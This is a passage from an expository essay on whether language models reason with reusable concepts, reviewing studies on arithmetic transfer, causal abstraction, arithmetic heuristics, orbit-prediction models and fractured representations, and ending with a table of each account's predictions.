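Habits of reasoning in writing can't help a model that has to answer at once. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested such models in a small experiment in *Nothing from Something*. They trained models the size of GPT-2 on 10,000 sums such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. No sum contained zero as one of its numbers or as the whole answer, but the models did see the digit in answers such as 10 and 20. The models then had to solve sums such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

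One model had already been trained on ordinary English, while another started from random weights. Zeng and colleagues removed mathematical symbols from the English texts and turned most numbers into words, so the texts could mention "nothing" or "zero" but contained no arithmetic.

Neither model could handle sums containing zero without examples. With 64 such sums mixed into its training, the model previously trained on English got more than 60% of the test sums right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. On average, it needed 48.5% fewer examples than the other model to reach the same accuracy.

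Zeng and colleagues raise the possibility that the word "nothing" gave the model a concept to attach to the new digit, but they say they don't know what the model carried over from language, or which parts of the network were responsible. They measured the saving only for zero, so reading English may simply leave a network with weights that learn any new symbol faster. One could test this by measuring the saving for the digit 4 as well, or by removing "nothing", "none" and "zero" from the texts. If the saving stayed the same, those words would not be the reason.

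The experiment suggests that zero was hard because it is at the end of the range of digits. When the researchers withheld other digits instead, the model did best on those in the middle and worst on zero and nine. In arithmetic with only the digits 0 to 7, it did worst on zero and seven. A digit in the middle has more neighbours with similar representations, so the model may use them to estimate how that digit behaves. Such estimates rely on resemblance, as with the chairs and sofas, and they work poorly at the edge of what a model has learned.

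### The same method or the same topic?

The pigeonhole principle is that if there are more things than boxes to put them in, at least two things must share a box. Among any eight whole numbers, two leave the same remainder when divided by 7, because there are only seven possible remainders. Among any five points in a square with sides of length 2, two are at most √2 apart, because the square divides into four smaller squares with diagonals of length √2. One problem is about numbers and the other about distances, but their relations correspond, as those of the carmaker and the clinic do.

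Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, used such problems to compare two kinds of practice. To prepare a model for pigeonhole problems in geometry, they trained one copy on pigeonhole problems in number theory and another on geometry problems solved by a different method, counting the unwanted cases and subtracting them from the total. They repeated this for the other three combinations of topic and method. Each training set served once as the same-method set and once as the same-topic set, so one set being better training material couldn't explain the overall result.

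Across five models, accuracy averaged 14.3 percentage points higher after practice on problems with the same method than after practice on problems on the same topic. In a second design, with probability, combinatorics and two other methods, the advantage was 10.8 points. It appeared in all 40 comparisons, although the problems on the same topic were worded more like the test problems. In the first design, practice on the same topic with the wrong method lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 11.7 points.

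General habits can't easily explain this, because both copies saw much the same style of reasoning in worked solutions written by one language model. The result is therefore the best evidence here that what a model learns follows the structure of a problem. But the advantage was very uneven. On pigeonhole problems in geometry, Llama-3-8B scored 38.8% after practice on the same method and 3.3% after practice on the same topic. On the other geometry problems, the scores were 3.8% and 1.5%. Pigeonhole answers often come from one short recipe (count the boxes and add one), which a model could learn without matching any relations. Goudarzi and colleagues also compared the wording of the problems but not of the solutions, and they say they can't identify the mechanism from accuracy.

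A fuller comparison would vary habits and relations separately. Copies of one model would practise on solutions of equal length from the same teacher, all on topics different from the test:

| Practice solutions | Prediction if habits explain the benefit | Prediction if relations explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Same relations, with checking | Helps | Helps |
| Same relations, no checking | Little help | Helps |
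| Different relations, with checking | Helps | Little help |
| Different relations, no checking | Little help | Little help |

Both explanations could be partly true, in which case the first group should gain the most. Goudarzi and colleagues varied the relations. Ren and colleagues varied the habits but also changed the length of the solutions.

In the carmaker example, one copy of a model could train on stories in which companies hide a fault and lose their customers' trust when someone reveals it. Another copy could train on stories with the same companies, faults and distrust, but in which customers lose trust first and the companies start hiding things as a result. Both copies would then predict what will happen at the clinic. If training had only made them suspicious of organisations that hide things, they should give much the same answer.

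## Could something other than a concept graph explain the evidence?

Much of the evidence so far fits a concept graph, but almost any evidence would. A neural network is itself a graph, with units as nodes and weights as edges, and we can draw any calculation as steps joined by arrows. If the claim that models reason with a concept graph means only that we can draw such a graph, no experiment could disprove it.

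The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem when they argued that, on a naive definition of computing, almost any physical object computes almost anything. For example, if a cup of tea cools from 70 degrees to 60 and then to 50, and we label these temperatures "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin", the tea has gone from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) defends the common reply that a system carries out a computation only if changing its parts changes what happens next in the way the computation requires. If we label 65 degrees "California" and set the tea to that temperature, it should go on to "Sacramento", but it still cools to 50 degrees, which is "Austin". Claude 3.5 Haiku passed this test when Lindsey and colleagues switched on its California features and it answered "Sacramento".

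Interventions don't remove the problem entirely, because researchers still choose which activations count as Texas. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may use any mathematical function to translate activations into the algorithm's steps. The proof assumes fairly weak conditions, such as that different inputs always produce different activations. The match is possible because a flexible enough function can compute the steps itself, even if the network doesn't. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues used untrained language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Bo went out, and Bo gave a drink to" with the right name. The models matched an algorithm for this task in 100% of the interventions.

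Researchers therefore restrict the translation, usually to linear functions such as rotations. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), some neuroscientists think that linear functions allow too much, while others think they allow too little.

### What a real concept graph would have to do

To be testable, the claim that a model reasons with a concept graph must rule out some possible results. If a model stores "capital of" as one reusable relation, it should use the same internal parts in a geography quiz, a crossword clue and a story about a diplomat. Disabling those parts should make it fail to name capitals in all three, while it can still identify Texas as a state. Researchers would have to find those parts using only the quiz and predict the other failures in advance. If the model could still solve the crossword clue, it would have at least two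 separate ways of finding capitals, and "capital of" would be our label for both rather than a single relation stored in the model.

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, ran a similar test on numbers. They used a version of Gemma that accepts both text and images, so that it could reach 52 from 17 + 35 or 91 − 39, typed or shown as a picture. For each of the four combinations, they found 22 directions in the activations that control the answer. Copying the values along those directions from one problem to another usually copied the answer too. They then used the directions from one combination to intervene in another, and measured

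recovery = (success with borrowed directions − success with random ones) / (success with the combination's own directions − success with random ones).

For example, if a combination's own directions work 82% of the time, borrowed ones 42% and random ones 2%, the recovery is (42 − 2)/(82 − 2), or 50%.

Recovery averaged 77.3% between addition and subtraction in the same format, but only 53.2% between text and images for the same operation. The second figure rose to 91.4% when the researchers rotated and rescaled each change before applying it. For example, the step from 52 to 71 might be (2, 0) in text and (0, 1.3) in images. A random rotation didn't work, so the model seems to arrange numbers in much the same way for text and images, but along different directions.

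It is hard to say whether this counts as one node for 52 or as two, one for text and one for images. Intervening along the text directions has much less effect on images, which suggests two. The matching arrangement suggests a single concept in two sets of coordinates, but the researchers supplied the rotation between them, and the model may have nothing that performs it. They also intervened in layer 43 of 48, by which point the model has probably finished the sum. The experiment therefore shows how the model represents a result, but not whether it uses the same method to add numbers in text and in images.

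### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, the largest with 70 billion weights, solve problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced the activation of one part at a time with its activation from a different problem to find which parts affected the answer most. A few attention heads carried the numbers to the last token, where MLPs in the middle and late layers produced the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, roughly 1.5%, were enough to do this.

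Llama 3 8B does the subtraction by adding up the effects of different neurons, none of which computes the answer alone. One neuron is strongly active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range more likely as the answer, including the right answer, 158, and 30 wrong ones. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. If some neurons made results that end in 8 more likely, and others did the same for results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, then 158 would be the only number in the range that fits both patterns.

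Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems that fit the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems fell less. If the model had a single "minus" relation, disabling it should instead have stopped all subtraction. However, these models read a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that reads one digit at a time might be more likely to learn the column-by-column method taught in school.

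Later studies haven't found the school method either. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for the carry, the 1 that moves to the next column when 7 + 8 makes 15. A probe could read the carry from the activations of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, but changing the carry rarely changed the answer as predicted. Dalton tested this on 64 pairs of problems in which a different carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. In the fully trained model, one method of swapping the carry produced the predicted answer 12.5% of the time, and another never did. Dalton may have intervened in the wrong places, or the model may store the carry in a non-linear form. The carry did matter in the model's written reasoning, where blocking attention to statements about carries changed later predictions more than blocking attention to random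 statements did.

A model may also have several methods. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested addition of numbers of different lengths. One formula predicted the accuracy of Gemini Flash and DeepSeek at each length but failed completely for Gemini Pro. When the prompt made all three models follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, the formula worked for Gemini Pro too, which suggests that Gemini Pro normally changes its method with the length of the numbers. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites models that did well on ordinary addition but poorly when the problems used unfamiliar symbols. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) cautions that rules of thumb and exact computation may coexist in the same model.

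Rules of thumb can also be parts that different problems share. With numbers up to 1,000, nearly 26,000 different subtractions have a result between 150 and 180, so a neuron for that range covers much more than one answer. More than half of the neurons important for each operation were also important for another. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The same feature was active in some citations, where the model had to work out a journal's publication year from its volume number.

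Many small shared rules could still form a network, but its nodes would be things like "result between 150 and 180" rather than the numbers and operations people have in mind. A lesson would carry over only to cases that trigger the same rules.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity,

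F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. Newton's law also explains the tides and the fall of an apple, which Kepler's ellipses don't.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that can predict orbits has learned the law of gravity. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position from the earlier ones. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

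Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet instead of its position. This should have been easy if the model already used gravity to predict orbits, but its force predictions were poor, even for our own solar system. They next trained it on forces from thousands of solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time, so the examples contained enough information to find it.

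The strange formulas don't show that the model learned those laws, because the program will find some formula for almost any set of errors. But no single law fits the model's answers, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model relied on task-specific rules that don't generalise.

The results for the board game Othello were more mixed. Models trained to predict moves tended to confuse different boards if the same moves were legal on both. But this training raised a transformer's accuracy at judging which player had more pieces from 75% to 96%, so some of what it had learned was useful for a new task.

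Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the orbit model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. At the start of training, neighbouring intervals were no more alike to the model than distant ones, and it never learned a good map of space. Liu and colleagues gave their models the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then used probes to look for Newton's forces and Kepler's ellipses in the activations. A score of 1 means that a probe could recover the quantity perfectly:

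| Positions the model could see | Forces | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| The last 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| The last 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

So the model with more information learned Kepler's method, and it also made better predictions. With only two positions, a model can hardly avoid the force, because

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²,

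and the acceleration comes from gravity. Liu and colleagues also didn't repeat the test that the original model had failed, in which it had to use what it knew about orbits for a new task. Their work shows that the failure depends on the design of the model, but not that a model with the right quantity in its activations would apply it elsewhere.

Both orbit models were trained only on coordinates, so they may be poor guides to language models, whose training text discusses gravity in thousands of contexts. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. For each of five solar systems, the prompt gave 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that those ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other positions were poor, although all three could surely have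 stated Newton's law. Newer models may well do better.

A language model could learn about scandals the way the orbit model learned about planets. It might predict very well what happens to carmakers because it has read about many of them, without representing that exposure causes distrust. It would then have much less basis for predicting what happens to a clinic.

### Two ways to draw a skull

In the orbit experiment, a new task exposed the model's weakness. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that a network can be badly organised inside even if all its outputs are right. They compared two tiny networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the whole picture, so the researchers could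 see all of the network's outputs. They could also show each neuron's activation as a picture.

The original network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing ones they liked, which the program then altered at random. Its ancestors produced symmetrical pictures long before any of them produced a skull. Kumar and colleagues gave a second network the same layout but random starting weights, then trained it in the usual way to copy the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

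The bred network represents the skull's left and right sides together and has separate neurons for features such as the mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network has no symmetry until its last layer, and changing its weights distorts the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call its representation fractured, because it handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect each other. They also looked for order they might have missed by reading the network's activations in other ways, but found the same disorder.

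If a language model's concept of trust were fractured, the model might have one piece for carmakers and another for clinics. It could still give good answers about both, so ordinary test questions wouldn't reveal the fracture. But further training on carmakers might change only the first piece.

The evidence that language models are fractured in this way is much weaker. Kumar and colleagues didn't look inside one, and relied mostly on odd failures. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but always counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as ten animals. It might have had separate ways of adding stationery and birds, but it would also make this error if it had a single way of adding and the word "geese" disrupted it. GPT-4 got both right. Kumar and colleagues say that it may have unified its methods or may have seen enough examples to hide the fracture.

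They also acknowledge that training on one picture does little to make a network learn symmetry, and that training on trillions of skulls might do so. Li and Webb's small models support this idea, since they developed variables only when trained on many examples. But Kumar and colleagues point out that a language model will always have few examples at the frontier of knowledge, where general concepts would be most useful.

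### What the achievements of 2026 imply

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes how quickly opinions about AI reasoning have swung. Researchers at Apple called it an "illusion of thinking" that failed on surprisingly simple problems. Then models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 a model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in one attempt.

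In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859, so Claude can't have memorised a proof. This result rules out the idea that models only repeat what they have read. It also counts against versions of the heuristic account in which rules of thumb work only on problems much like those in training.

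You can't tell from a correct proof how the model found it. A model that writes out its reasoning can try many ideas and build on the ones that work. If a program checks each step and rejects mistakes, even unreliable rules of thumb can help. Good steps could also come from a concept graph or a set of variables, and the finished proof would look the same.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported that on research tasks, models of the same period reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. These habits don't necessarily mean that models are bad at drawing on distant fields. A concept graph should make it possible to apply an existing idea to a new problem, and relying on a first attempt could be a poor working habit that has nothing to do with how a model stores relations.

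### What each account predicts

Problems on which these accounts predict different answers or different failures could separate them, but problems that are merely harder won't. The continuous account, Zhou and colleagues' smooth flow of activations, also risks being empty, because a smooth curve can pass through any list of points. The symbolic account relies on variables, like the A and B that Yang and colleagues traced through attention heads, and on binding each one to a value.

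The table gives the predictions of a pure version of each account. A real model might combine them, for example by using variables to track who deceived whom and rules of thumb to guess what happens next.

| Account | A new entity, such as an unknown clinic | A fact learned in one direction | A relation disabled using one kind of prompt | A distant analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept graph | The model can use known relations as soon as the text links the clinic to known concepts | Available in reverse if edges work both ways | The same relation fails on every topic, and other relations survive | Works if the relations match, even if no details do |
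| Narrow heuristics | Works if the clinic triggers rules learned from similar cases | Unavailable in reverse unless training included that direction | Partial failures, mostly on similar prompts | Gets worse as the details become less alike |
| Continuous flow | Works if the clinic's activations are close to those of familiar cases, and gets gradually worse with distance | No clear prediction | Damage spreads gradually to nearby activations, whatever the relation | Works if both situations produce a flow of similar shape |
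| Symbolic variables | Works at once, even if the clinic's name is nonsense | A general rule can reverse a fact in the prompt, but a fact in the weights must first be recalled | Every task that uses the same rule fails, whatever the values of its variables | Works if the model assigns the roles correctly |
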